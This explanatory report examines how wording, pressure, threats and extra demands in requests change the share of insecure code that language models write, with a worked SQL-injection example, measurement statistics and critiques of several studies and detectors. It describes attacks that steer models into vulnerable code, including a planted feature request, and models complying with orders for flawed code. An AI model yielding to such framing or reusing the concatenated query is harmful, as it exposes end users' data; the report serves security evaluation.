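# User framing, pressure and the security of model-generated code

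## What insecure code is and how a request can change it

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from a description in ordinary words. Developers use such models in chat windows, inside code editors and as agents that edit a whole project. The code can do what the developer wanted and still let a stranger read or delete data. How often this happens depends partly on how the developer phrased the request. Since 2021 researchers have tried to measure this effect by changing a request's tone, adding a deadline or an extra demand, or leaving something out, and then counting how many of the resulting programs are unsafe. Their results need careful reading because "pressure" from the user can mean a change to the wording alone or to the task itself.

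### One lookup, written twice

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database, and a developer asks a model for a function that takes a customer's name from the search form on the shop's website and returns that customer's orders. The database takes its instructions in SQL, a query language. The function can paste the name straight into the text of the instruction, which programmers call string concatenation:

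```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Or it can leave a placeholder in the instruction and hand the name over separately, as a parameterised query:

```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
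```

A developer who tests both functions with a customer who has orders, and then with one who has none, gets identical results. They differ on input that nobody types in good faith. A single quotation mark ends a piece of text in SQL, so a visitor who enters `x' OR 'a'='a` turns the first function's instruction into this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the visitor receives every customer's orders. The second function searches for a customer whose name is that string and finds nobody. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, shows the same contrast in Java in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. With placeholders, the developer fixes all the SQL first and passes in the values afterwards, so the database can always distinguish code from data. OWASP describes these queries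 as "simple to write and easier to understand than dynamic queries", so the safe version takes the programmer no extra effort here.

The flaw in the first function, SQL injection, is a vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public catalogue of types of weakness. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A weakness is a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. Researchers use the catalogue's numbers as labels, and SQL injection is CWE-89. According to MITRE's *CWE-89* entry, it can let an attacker read and alter data, bypass a login and, in some cases, execute system commands.

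Functional tests sometimes catch such a flaw by luck. A tester who tried the name O'Reilly would see the first function fail, because the apostrophe breaks the query. But a hasty repair might just strip apostrophes from names. MITRE notes that this could lower the risk of injection while getting the name wrong.

### Why the request rarely mentions security

The developer in the example never wrote "and make sure that visitors cannot run SQL of their own", and few people would. A functional requirement describes what should happen with the input the requester has in mind, and anyone can check it in a demonstration, whereas a security requirement covers all other input. MITRE's glossary calls a product's security policy "generally implicit", meaning that the policy is contained in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Preventing visitors from running their own SQL is an implicit security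 requirement, which a competent programmer meets by using a parameterised query without being asked, much as an electrician earths a socket.

A model may not supply the safeguard. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that a model of this kind produces the most likely continuation of the preceding text, which need not be the best one, and public code contains many concatenated queries. In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that current models' safe habits come mostly from regularities in the training code rather than an explicit training objective, so the models easily drop them when a request explicitly states another goal. This is plausible, but a model dropping a safeguard under pressure does not by itself show how the model learned it.

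The model also receives more than the user's message. Most products put a system prompt before it, containing standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the product. If the system prompt in the shop's coding tool requires parameterised queries everywhere, the requirement becomes explicit, even though the developer's message is the same.

### Five ways to change a request

S is the set of programs that satisfy the developer's request as worded, and K is the set of programs that are secure in the respect at issue. For the lookup, K contains the programs in which nothing a visitor types can run as SQL. The concatenated function is in S but not in K, and the parameterised one is in both. A model samples its answer from a probability distribution over programs. The insecure output rate is the share of a model's answers that contain a vulnerability, measured over a set of tasks,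 and it estimates how often the sampled program is outside K. S′ is the set of programs that satisfy the request after someone has altered it.

| Change to the request | Effect on the set of acceptable programs | The lookup, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | S′ = S | The developer adds that a manager is waiting |
| Competing requirement | S′ is smaller than S, but S′ ∩ K is not empty | Visitors must be able to choose the column that sorts the results |
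| Trade-off demand | S′ ∩ K is empty | Visitors must be able to type any SQL condition they like |
| Omitted detail | S′ is larger than S | The request no longer mentions the website's search form |
| Explicit order for insecure code | S′ lies wholly outside K, because the request names the flaw | The developer asks for concatenation of the visitor's raw input |

Framing gives the cleanest test of whether wording affects security. Mentioning a waiting manager rules out no program, and a parameterised query takes no longer to write than an insecure one, so if the insecure output rate rises, the wording is responsible. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote coding requests in the style of workplace persuasion, suggests a mechanism that doesn't require models to have feelings. Urgent or coercive phrases may appear alongside short, task-focused answers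 in the training text, which would make such answers more likely. Framing can be hard to separate from a change to the task. "I need this quickly" is framing, but "just give me something quick" might be a request for a shorter program, which would rule out longer ones.

The sorting column in the table is a competing requirement that makes the safe solution harder to reach. A placeholder can stand for a value but, as OWASP explains, not for a column name or the direction of a sort. A secure program must therefore also compare the visitor's choice with a list of permitted columns and insert only a name from that list, whereas concatenation handles values and column names the same way. Li and colleagues divide such demands into added functions and added engineering constraints (simplicity, low latency, few libraries), and require that neither kind conflict with security. In their example, which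 is close to the shop's lookup, a model first wrote a safe, parameterised search for a student record in an XML file. When they asked for partial matching or less complex code, it used concatenation instead. A secure answer existed each time, so the model failed, but this is weaker evidence about wording than a framing result would be, because the task had also changed.

A trade-off demand has no secure answer. The original property forbids running whatever SQL a visitor types. The shop could limit the damage by giving the function a database account with few privileges, but the function would still violate the property. A careful programmer objects or proposes something narrower, such as a fixed menu of filters. An experiment with requests of this kind measures whether the model does the same, and its figures should not be averaged with those for framing.

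The effect of omitting a detail is harder to predict. Once the request no longer mentions the search form, programs that read the name from a file or from a constant in the source also count as answers. Both the secure and the insecure parts of S can grow, so the definitions don't determine whether the rate rises or falls. The omission does remove the clue that a stranger supplies the name. It also makes grading less certain, because an attacker can't exploit the concatenation of a constant that no outsider controls. A grader who marks that program as vulnerable is assuming a website that the request didn't mention.

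An explicit order has the same effect on the sets as a trade-off demand, except that the user requests the flaw itself rather than something useful that entails it. If the model complies, the result is evidence of obedience. Explicit orders can also be a poor way to obtain vulnerable code. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Peng and colleagues wrote insecure implementation hints directly into task descriptions and succeeded in only 5.4% of cases for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an outsider plant a script in a web page.

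### Who the adversary is

Researchers use "adversarial user" for people with very different aims. The term does not cover a visitor who attacks the finished software, for instance by typing a stray quotation mark into it, because that visitor never talks to the model.

A hostile user wants vulnerable code and words the request to get it. This user could usually write the flaw by hand, so the danger is mainly in cases where the code ends up in someone else's product or the model makes it look trustworthy.

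Other work considers honest users who unknowingly give the model an attacker's text. Li and colleagues imagine an attacker who, as an outside contributor to a software project, can file a feature request but cannot change the code. A developer passes the request to a model, the model writes a working but vulnerable feature, and the developer merges it. The attacker writes no code, and a reviewer sees only a sensible-looking request and a program that fulfils it.

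Other users mean no harm and are simply in a hurry. Deaconu and colleagues start from these users, reasoning that developers under tight deadlines naturally express urgency to colleagues and presumably to software too. For hurried users, the relevant measure is the average rate of insecure output across the requests people actually type. An attacker, whether a user or a third party, can search for the one phrasing that works, so the worst case matters more. A high success rate in an attack study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use under pressure, and a small average effect does not mean a model is protected against deliberate attacks.

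### The first measurements

Pearce and colleagues ran the first systematic study in 2021, on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool then in technical preview. They wrote 89 incomplete programs in which a naive completion could introduce a known CWE, and requested up to 25 completions for each. They judged about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable, partly with an automatic scanner and partly by hand. They deliberately chose tasks that are easy to get wrong, so the figure does not describe everyday code. They also checked each program only for the one weakness its task was designed to test, and did not check whether the programs worked.

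The same paper contains an early test of wording, using seventeen slightly different versions of one task on a database function much like the shop's. The unaltered version produced 6 vulnerable completions out of 25. Misspelling words in the comments and names produced 13 out of 23. Adding a comment that began "in a secure manner" produced 10 out of 25, though with samples this small, the increase over the unaltered version could easily be due to chance. Neighbouring code had a much larger effect. When the file already contained a secure database function, none of 18 completions was vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when it contained an insecure one.

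For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants, most of them students, five security-related tasks. Thirty-three had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 did not. They report that on one task, adding a student to a database table, 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others (p = 0.041). The assistant often produced a working query that used string concatenation, and participants copied it.

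That comparison is uncertain because the paper's own table of answers puts the unassisted figure at 21%, or 3 people out of 14 instead of 1, and with that count the difference would no longer be statistically significant. Across all five tasks, the estimated effect of having an assistant was less secure code, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The participants also knew that the problems were "security-related", which requests at work seldom mention. On every task, the assisted group showed misplaced confidence, rating their answers as more secure, on average, than the unassisted group rated theirs.

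Later results were somewhat better. A replication of the Copilot study, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to the literature review in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). The same review cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than those without. But newer models still produce insecure code. In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, Flood (2026) tested 27 configurations of models and coding tools on 730 everyday coding prompts, none of which mentioned security. Automated checks rated 31.6% of the samples fully vulnerable.

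## Measuring a shift in the insecure output rate

Researchers test whether pressure makes code less secure by comparing the insecure output rate for neutral requests with the rate for requests altered to add pressure. Their methods for counting answers and identifying vulnerable programs can exaggerate the difference or even reverse its sign.

### The same tasks, asked twice

In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 100 coding tasks in neutral wording, then the same 100 with a sentence of pressure added, and takes one answer each time. With neutral wording, 30 of the answers are insecure. Under pressure, 20 of the 70 tasks that had secure answers get insecure ones, and 5 of the 30 that had insecure answers get secure ones.

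| | Insecure under pressure | Secure under pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure under the neutral request | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Insecure under the neutral request | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The insecure output rate rises from 30% to 45%, an increase of 15 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. This could be reported as "50% more insecure code". Percentage points are more useful to a team that wants to know how many extra insecure outputs to expect, here 15 in every 100 requests. The ratio depends heavily on the starting rate. If the rate had risen by the same 15 points from 5%, the ratio would be 4.

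Some studies instead count security regressions, which are tasks that the model solved securely at first but insecurely under pressure. The regression rate is their share of the tasks first solved securely, here 20/70, or 28.6%. This measure suits attack studies, because an attacker wants insecure code where the model would otherwise have written secure code. But it leaves out the five tasks that went from insecure to secure. If there had been 20 such tasks instead of 5, the insecure output rate would have been 30% with and without pressure, and the regression rate would still have been 28.6%.

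Chance alone can produce a figure like that. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of writing insecure code on every task, and the pressure has no effect. If the model attempts 100 tasks twice, about 70 will come out secure the first time. About 21 of those will come out insecure the second time, while about 21 of the other 30 will turn secure. The regression rate is then 30%. A study that keeps only the tasks the model first solved securely leaves out the gains that would cancel those losses.

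McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 25 tasks whose result changed. If pressure made no difference, each of these tasks would be as likely to have improved as to have got worse. The test statistic is (20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 9, and chance would produce a value at least this large about 3 times in 1,000. Comparing 30 out of 100 with 45 out of 100 as unrelated groups would give a probability of nearly 30 in 1,000, so pairing makes the experiment more sensitive.

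An exact version of the test also exists, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly and gives 4 in 1,000. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the versions, calls the exact one overly cautious and favours a small adjustment to it, the mid-p test. Here the mid-p test gives about 2.5 in 1,000. The choice matters more when few tasks change. With only five changed tasks, the exact test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold even if all five got worse.

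Even the clear result in the example leaves the size of the effect uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 24 percentage points. Smaller effects are easy to miss with 100 tasks. If the output changed from secure to insecure on 15 tasks and from insecure to secure on 10, the insecure output rate would rise by five percentage points, but the exact test would give a p-value of 0.42.

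Testing many wordings raises the chance of a false positive. If ten wordings have no effect and each is tested separately at the 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of passing security warnings to a model, using McNemar's test on paired tasks and a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

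### Several tries at one task

If a model has a 30% chance of writing insecure code on each try, the chance of at least one insecure answer in three independent tries is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. Comparing three tries with an added sentence to one try of the neutral request would therefore suggest an effect of almost 36 percentage points, even if the sentence had no effect. Attack studies often retry, as Li and colleagues do with their tool U-SPLOIT, because a real attacker would, but the neutral request then needs the same number of tries.

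The inflation from retrying depends on how the risk is spread across tasks. If the model always writes insecure code on 30 of 100 tasks and never on the other 70, retrying doesn't change the 30% rate. The overall rate alone doesn't show how the risk is spread.

Multiple tries can also make a model look safer. If each try has a 30% chance of producing an insecure answer, the chance that three tries include at least one secure answer is 97.3%. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, report a measure of this kind, func-sec@k, the probability that at least one of k answers both works and passes a security test. They drew 100 answers from each of 32 models for each of 119 tasks and compared successive releases from seven developers.

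Their main outcome was the gap between the probability of getting a working program and the probability of getting one that is both working and secure. Between Qwen's first and second flagship releases, the gap was practically unchanged for a single try (up 0.5 points, p = 0.84) but widened by 7.4 points for fifty tries (p = 0.005). Between Google's first and third releases, the gap did not change significantly for a single try but narrowed by 10.7 points for fifty tries. The single-try result is the relevant one for a developer who accepts the first suggestion.

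### The controls a study needs

Before attributing a rise in the insecure output rate to pressure, a researcher has to rule out the model's randomness by sampling each request repeatedly. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness) to zero helps but does not always make the output repeatable. Lunghi and colleagues got identical programs each time from a model they ran themselves, but not from models they accessed over the internet, so they ran the online models three times.

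*Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) reports that one model's overall security rate varied by at most 0.38% across five runs at temperature zero. This suggests that the average is stable, but results on individual tasks can still change in both directions and cancel out. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) describes collecting three independent answers per task to find out whether the model produces a vulnerability consistently or only by chance in one answer.

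Sampling more answers per task does not replace adding more tasks. If a model always builds its query by concatenation in one database task, ten samples will contain the same flaw ten times. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore treated all results for a task as one cluster in their statistics.

The next control is a neutral rewording, which changes the words but adds no pressure. If neutral rewordings move the rate by eight points in either direction, an eight-point rise under a deadline is weak evidence that the deadline had an effect. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), which studies the effect of how well-formed a request is, includes a check of this sort. It repeated its experiment with two sets of rewritten requests. One set changed the words and sentence structure, and the other changed the order of the information. The original trend appeared in both.

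An experiment with an added demand needs its own control, because any extra requirement gives the model more to do. To test whether asking for simpler code makes the shop's order lookup less secure, a researcher should also try a demand of equal length that is unrelated to security, such as returning each order as a dictionary. If that demand raises the insecure output rate from 30% to 40%, and the demand for simplicity raises it from 30% to 45%, only 5 of the 15 points are due to asking for simplicity. A test of framing should likewise include an irrelevant sentence as long as the one about the deadline.

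### When the detector makes mistakes

So far the example has assumed that the researcher always knows which programs are insecure. Suppose instead that an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's code, does the sorting. It recognises 90% of the insecure programs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the secure ones (its specificity). The rate it reports is:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

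This gives 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34% for the neutral requests and 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 55% = 46% for the pressured ones, so the true gap of 15 points is measured as 12. In general, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.8, as long as the judge has the same error rates in both conditions.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) reverses the same algebra to recover the true rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.8 turns 34% back into 30% and 46% back into 45%. To estimate the judge's error rates, the researcher needs a sample of programs labelled by hand. In one of the paper's examples, with a less accurate judge, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited unlabelled ones.

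Judge errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between conditions. Suppose hurried requests produce terse code in which the judge detects only 60% of the flaws. The judge then flags 0.6 × 45% + 0.1 × 55% = 32.5% of outputs under pressure, slightly below the 34% for neutral requests, although the true rate has risen from 30% to 45%. Correcting both figures with the neutral condition's error rates makes the mistake slightly worse, giving 28.1% under pressure and 30% for neutral requests.

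*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this kind of reversal on real data, though with exam questions rather than code. On biology questions, one judge's combined score (again sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, close to guessing, for another's. Correcting both models' results with one set of error rates produced a result that looked certain but was in the wrong direction. Framing experiments therefore need some hand-labelled answers from each condition.

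*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested model judges of code in five programming languages and found all of them highly susceptible to superficial changes. Comments that claimed authority or praised the code made the judges more lenient, and larger models were not reliably more robust. The paper tested judgments of correctness, not security, but a framing that changes how many reassuring comments a model writes could mislead a security judge in the same way. A framing study should also hide the user's request from the judge, since the pressure in it might affect the judge directly.

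### Analysers, tests and judges

Static analysers are the easiest detectors to use, and they look for vulnerable patterns without running the code. Bandit checks Python programs against a set of rules, while CodeQL also follows data from where it enters a program to where the program uses it. Both can miss many vulnerabilities. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human reviewers found it in 73.84%.

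Lunghi and colleagues compared the warnings of Bandit and a similar tool, Semgrep, with independent verdicts on working programs written by three models. On SecEvalPlus, a set of Python tasks with security tests, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs. With a detector that catches 5% of flaws and raises no false alarms, the 15-point rise in the invented example would appear as a rise of less than one point.

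On another benchmark, RiskyPy, the analysers flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs, but they also flagged at least three quarters of all working programs, secure or not, so a flagged program was hardly more likely to be insecure than any other. RiskyPy contains only tasks on which an analyser had already flagged a model's solution, so the high detection rate is weak evidence of how well analysers detect insecure code elsewhere.

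Executable tests run the program and attack it. If a test gets a shop's search form to return orders it should not reveal, the flaw is real. But a test covers only the attacks that whoever wrote it thought of, and every task needs its own test. An attack can also fail because the program is broken rather than secure.

In an experiment on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, Lunghi and colleagues passed an analyser's warnings to the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash while it was writing code. The share of applications that they could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked at all also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The most common warning was about the network address that the task required. When the model changed that address, nobody could reach the application, so attackers could not exploit it.

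The secure-and-functional rate guards against this mistake by counting only answers that pass both the functional tests and the security checks. In that experiment it fell from 38.9% to 28.6%, while the other measure showed an improvement of about ten points for the same programs. But the rate also falls when pressure makes a model write buggy but harmless code, so readers also need the share of working programs to tell whether a drop comes from insecure code or broken code.

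LLM judges can consider context that a static analyser's rules don't cover, and they don't need tests. The security company CrowdStrike used an LLM judge to score code in its study of irrelevant details in requests. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a small model trained as a judge clearly outperformed static analysers on a set of labelled vulnerable code. Such a judge may perform worse on code unlike its training examples.

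The labels used to check a judge can be uncertain too. When two experienced engineers independently labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues, they agreed on only 66%, and most of the disagreements arose because one was stricter. The LLM judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. Calculating a figure such as "90% sensitivity" means treating one set of labels as correct, even though specialists do not always agree on them.

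### One audit, opposite answers

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, applied several detectors to the same code and got results that disagree about the direction of an effect. They audited three methods that are supposed to make code models safer:

- SVEN places a learned prefix, made of numbers rather than words, in front of the request to steer the model towards secure code.
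- SafeCoder trains a model further on examples of secure programming.
- PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo write a program, checks it with a static analyser, repairs it with a second neural network and rewrites the prompt to match. It repeats this until the analyser finds nothing or the rounds run out.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, alter the comments and descriptions that came with each task. One version inverted the comments, turning advice such as validating input into its opposite. Another rephrased them as a student's informal questions, and two more cut them to a single remark or question. PromSec, which repairs existing code, also received false assurances of safety, explicit mentions of insecure practices, worked examples and up to 200 lines of unused code.

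Most of these changes are not framing as this report uses the term. Inverted comments request the flaw, so they test whether a model obeys an explicit order. GPT-4o wrote the student questions under instructions to make them lead to the vulnerability, so they change more than the tone.

The first round used each method's own tasks and scoring. Inverted comments lowered SVEN's share of secure code by about 13 points, from 93.7% to just under 81%, so its insecure output rate roughly tripled, from 6.3% to about 19%. SafeCoder's share of secure code fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. Student questions lowered the share by 9 points for SVEN and 2.7 points for SafeCoder, and removing the comments lowered SafeCoder's share by about the same amount as student questions did.

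SVEN also comes with a prefix that steers the model towards vulnerable code. With inverted comments, that version's security rate rose from 35.2% to 46.3%. If the comments had simply persuaded the model to write vulnerable code, both versions should have become less secure. The results fit better with the unfamiliar wording weakening the prefix's control over the model.

PromSec's output appeared to become more secure under every alteration. The share rated secure rose from 88% to 95% with inverted comments and to 98% with 200 lines of unused code. Tessa and colleagues suggest that difficult input triggers more rounds of repair. They also doubt these figures because they came from Bandit alone, and a program can pass Bandit's checks without being secure or even working. Lunghi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the audit, later measured this problem on RiskyPy. Methods guided by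 an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but an LLM judge confirmed a significant security gain in only 2.

The second round compared the methods on the same Python tasks, taken from the CodeSecEval benchmark. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o each assessed the code, and unit tests checked whether it worked and resisted attack. SVEN should have produced 670 programs, ten for each of 67 tasks, and the CodeSecEval percentages in the table are shares of 670.

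| SVEN, as measured by Tessa and colleagues | Original comments | Inverted comments |
|---|---|---|
| Own tasks: secure according to CodeQL | 93.7% | about 81% |
| CodeSecEval: produced any code | 79.4% | 63.0% |
| CodeSecEval: secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 61.0% |
| CodeSecEval: insecure according to CodeQL | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| CodeSecEval: secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| CodeSecEval: passed the unit tests | 5.8% | 1.3% |
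| CodeSecEval: "consensus" of all detectors | 7.0% | 9.3% |

With the original comments, CodeQL rated 66.3% of the expected output secure, but only 5.8% passed the unit tests. Much of this gap comes from broken code, since 46.0% of the expected programs were generated but could not run. The gap was wider for PromSec, with 98.5% rated secure and 13.3% passing the tests. With inverted comments, PromSec's secure rate rose to 99.4% while its pass rate fell to 3.1%, so the CodeQL results alone would make it look almost perfect.

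For SVEN, the direction of the effect depends on the set of tasks. On SVEN's own tasks, inverted comments roughly tripled the share of code that CodeQL flagged as insecure. On CodeSecEval, the share flagged by CodeQL fell from 13.1% to 1.9%. Part of this fall comes from empty answers, which contain no vulnerabilities and rose from 21% to 37% of requests. The share also fell among the programs SVEN did write, possibly because broken programs lack the complete patterns that CodeQL detects.

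GPT-4o and the unit tests give conflicting results on identical code, with one showing a small improvement and the other a large relative decline. Their different starting levels may contribute to this. If a method's measured secure rate starts at 94%, it has little room to improve, so a disturbance will mostly lower it, whereas a rate that starts at 7% can easily rise.

The rise in the consensus figure from 7.0% to 9.3% is not evidence that inverted comments made SVEN safer. Tessa and colleagues define consensus as passing every analyser and the unit tests, so the figure cannot exceed the lowest individual result, which was 5.8% before the change and 1.3% after it. The published values match GPT-4o's verdicts exactly, so they probably do not reflect the stated rule. The unit-test pass rate, which fell, is a better approximation of the secure-and-functional rate.

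The tests are imperfect too. In one printed in the paper, the task asks for a function that loads a login token with pickle, a Python storage format, but the test supplies the token in JSON, which pickle cannot read, so a program that followed the task would fail. Errors like this could make all three methods look worse than they are, but would not by themselves explain a change between two sets of comments.

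The small shifts are also uncertain. The 2.3-point rise is about 15 programs out of 670, and with ten answers per task, two tasks could account for it. Tessa and colleagues ran SVEN and SafeCoder once with a fixed random seed, reasoning that the same seed always reproduces the same output. But one seed does not show how much the results would vary with others, and they report no confidence intervals.

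The models in the audit are old and small by current standards. SVEN ran on versions of CodeGen with at most 6.1 billion parameters, and SafeCoder ran on the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. At the size used for the 93.7% figure, SVEN solves 11.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, on the first try. Santos de Moura and colleagues, using different tasks, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a working program on the first try 94% of the time, and that 28% of its answers worked but were insecure. Broken code explains much of SVEN's low score, but it would explain far less of a low score from a current model.

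## Tone, threats and deadlines

A developer who threatens a model, flatters it or mentions a deadline changes only the framing of a request. Deaconu and colleagues describe their experiment as the first large-scale study of such wording in coding requests. Threats led to more security warnings on one set of tasks but made no detectable difference on another. The warnings were minor, though, and none of the prompts contained a deadline.

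### Nine versions of one request

The prompts are based on "influence tactics", the categories workplace psychology uses for the ways people get colleagues to do things. In a questionnaire by Yukl and colleagues, employees report how often someone uses each of 11 tactics, answering four questions per tactic. Deaconu and colleagues dropped four tactics that don't suit a single request, such as offering to help with the work. For each of the other seven, they wrote a short text reflecting all four questions. They wrote two prompts for pressure because they could read its questions in two ways. A ninth, neutral prompt contains only the request for a solution.

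The last two columns of the table compare each prompt with the neutral one on LiveCodeBench, a set of puzzles from programming contests.

| Tactic | What the developer tells the model | Security warnings | Comments in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Passing the tests earns full credit and saves debugging | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Exchange | The developer will credit the model and keep its answer as the reference solution | No clear difference | Fewer |
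| Inspirational appeal | A good solution will encourage new programmers | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Ingratiation | The model is admirably skilled and the best qualified | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Personal appeal | The developer is asking a favour as a friend | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Legitimating | Official policy and a formal agreement require the task | No clear difference | More |
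| Pressure | The model must obey, the developer is watching, and poor work will have "very negative consequences" | More | Fewer |
| Pressure, second version | The same, except that the developer will review the finished work | More | No clear difference |

The researchers tested five open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters: three versions of Meta's Llama, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from Llama, and Qwen 3. Each model attempted 1,055 LiveCodeBench puzzles and 485 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which require repairing a real fault in an open-source project. The DeepSeek model answered each request once and the others answered three times, giving 123,435 answers on LiveCodeBench and 56,745 on SWE-bench Verified. The statistical tests use only the first answer to each request, about 47,000 on LiveCodeBench and 22,000 on SWE-bench Verified.

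Bandit, a static analyser for Python, counted the security warnings. On LiveCodeBench, the number of low-severity warnings varied with the tactic (p < 0.001). Both pressure prompts led to more of these warnings than the neutral prompt (p < 0.001 and p = 0.0004, after correction for multiple comparisons) and to fewer correct programs. On SWE-bench Verified, the tactic had no detectable effect on warnings (p = 0.60) or correctness (p = 0.45).

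### The size of the effect

Deaconu and colleagues give two measures of the effect on LiveCodeBench warnings. The first, partial eta squared, is 0.02 across all nine prompts together. This means the tactic accounts for about 2% of the variation in warning counts that remains after setting aside the variation due to other factors, such as the choice of model.

The second, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual programs vary. The paper reports values of up to 0.30. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If programs written for the neutral prompt averaged 0.2 warnings with a standard deviation of 0.5, a d of 0.30 would mean 15 more warnings per 100 programs. These averages are invented because the paper doesn't report the real ones. It also doesn't report the share of programs with at least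 one warning, so readers can't convert its result into an insecure output rate.

Even 0.30 may be too high for the typical case. The analysis included about 5,000 programs per prompt. With samples that large, the second pressure prompt's p-value of 0.0004 is consistent with a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations. The higher figure may apply only to the first pressure prompt, or only to some of the models.

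The extra length of the pressure prompts is unlikely to explain the result, because the exchange prompt is also much longer than the neutral one and drew fewer warnings than either pressure prompt (p = 0.001 and p = 0.01). The agreement between the two pressure prompts' results adds little confidence because the prompts differ in only one sentence.

Deaconu and colleagues report that the choice of model mattered more than the tactic for nearly every measure. Their account of which models did best on security is inconsistent. In the results, Llama 4 stands out for producing more warnings on LiveCodeBench, but the discussion lists it among the models that consistently did better on Bandit's checks.

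### Minor warnings on contest puzzles

Bandit grades its warnings as low, medium or high severity. Deaconu and colleagues compared only the low-severity warnings, because there were too few of the others. Bandit rates SQL built from strings as medium, so the comparison leaves out the flaw in the shop's first lookup function.

*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026), a study of weaknesses in Python code from language models, reports that low-severity warnings often concern coding habits such as poor exception handling. As the study's prompts became more structured and security-oriented, the low-severity share of warnings on GPT-4o's code rose from 32.0% to 43.5%, while the medium-severity share fell from 47.1% to 43.0%, so the high-severity share must have fallen too.

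Programs that solve contest puzzles also offer little to attack. A typical one reads some numbers or text, computes an answer and prints it. It has no database, login or other users' data to steal. Bandit will still warn about a Python `assert` statement, which stops the program if a condition is false, and about the ordinary random number generator, which is unsafe for passwords but fine for a puzzle.

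The pressure prompts may even have caused some warnings by making the models more careful. They demand work of "the highest possible standard", and a model might respond by adding `assert` statements as checks, each of which counts as a warning. The paper doesn't break the warnings down by type, so this is only a possibility. The demand also goes beyond framing, because if the highest standard includes security, an insecure program no longer satisfies the request.

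SWE-bench Verified is closer to ordinary software work, but its null result is weak evidence that threats are harmless there. Deaconu and colleagues compared security using only patches that compiled and passed the tests, and counted how many warnings each patch added or removed. This avoids treating broken code as safe, but it also shrinks the sample and leaves out the code from failed attempts. Only 28% of the smallest model's patches were valid Python, compared with 57% of the best model's.

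The results on SWE-bench were also less stable, with metrics changing by an average of 27% from one run to the next, compared with about 1% on LiveCodeBench. That much noise could easily hide an effect as small as the one on the puzzles, and the paper gives no confidence interval to show how large an effect the data rule out.

### Whether other models would react the same way

Four of the five models in the experiment belong to or derive from the Llama family, and none is a closed commercial model such as GPT or Claude. Deaconu and colleagues excluded closed models because of their cost and because others could not reproduce the results exactly. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026), a study of tone outside programming, compared polite and impolite requests in three languages. Llama was the most sensitive model, with response quality varying by 11.5% across tones, while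 GPT was more robust to hostile wording. A sample made up mostly of Llama models could therefore exaggerate the effect of threats on models in general.

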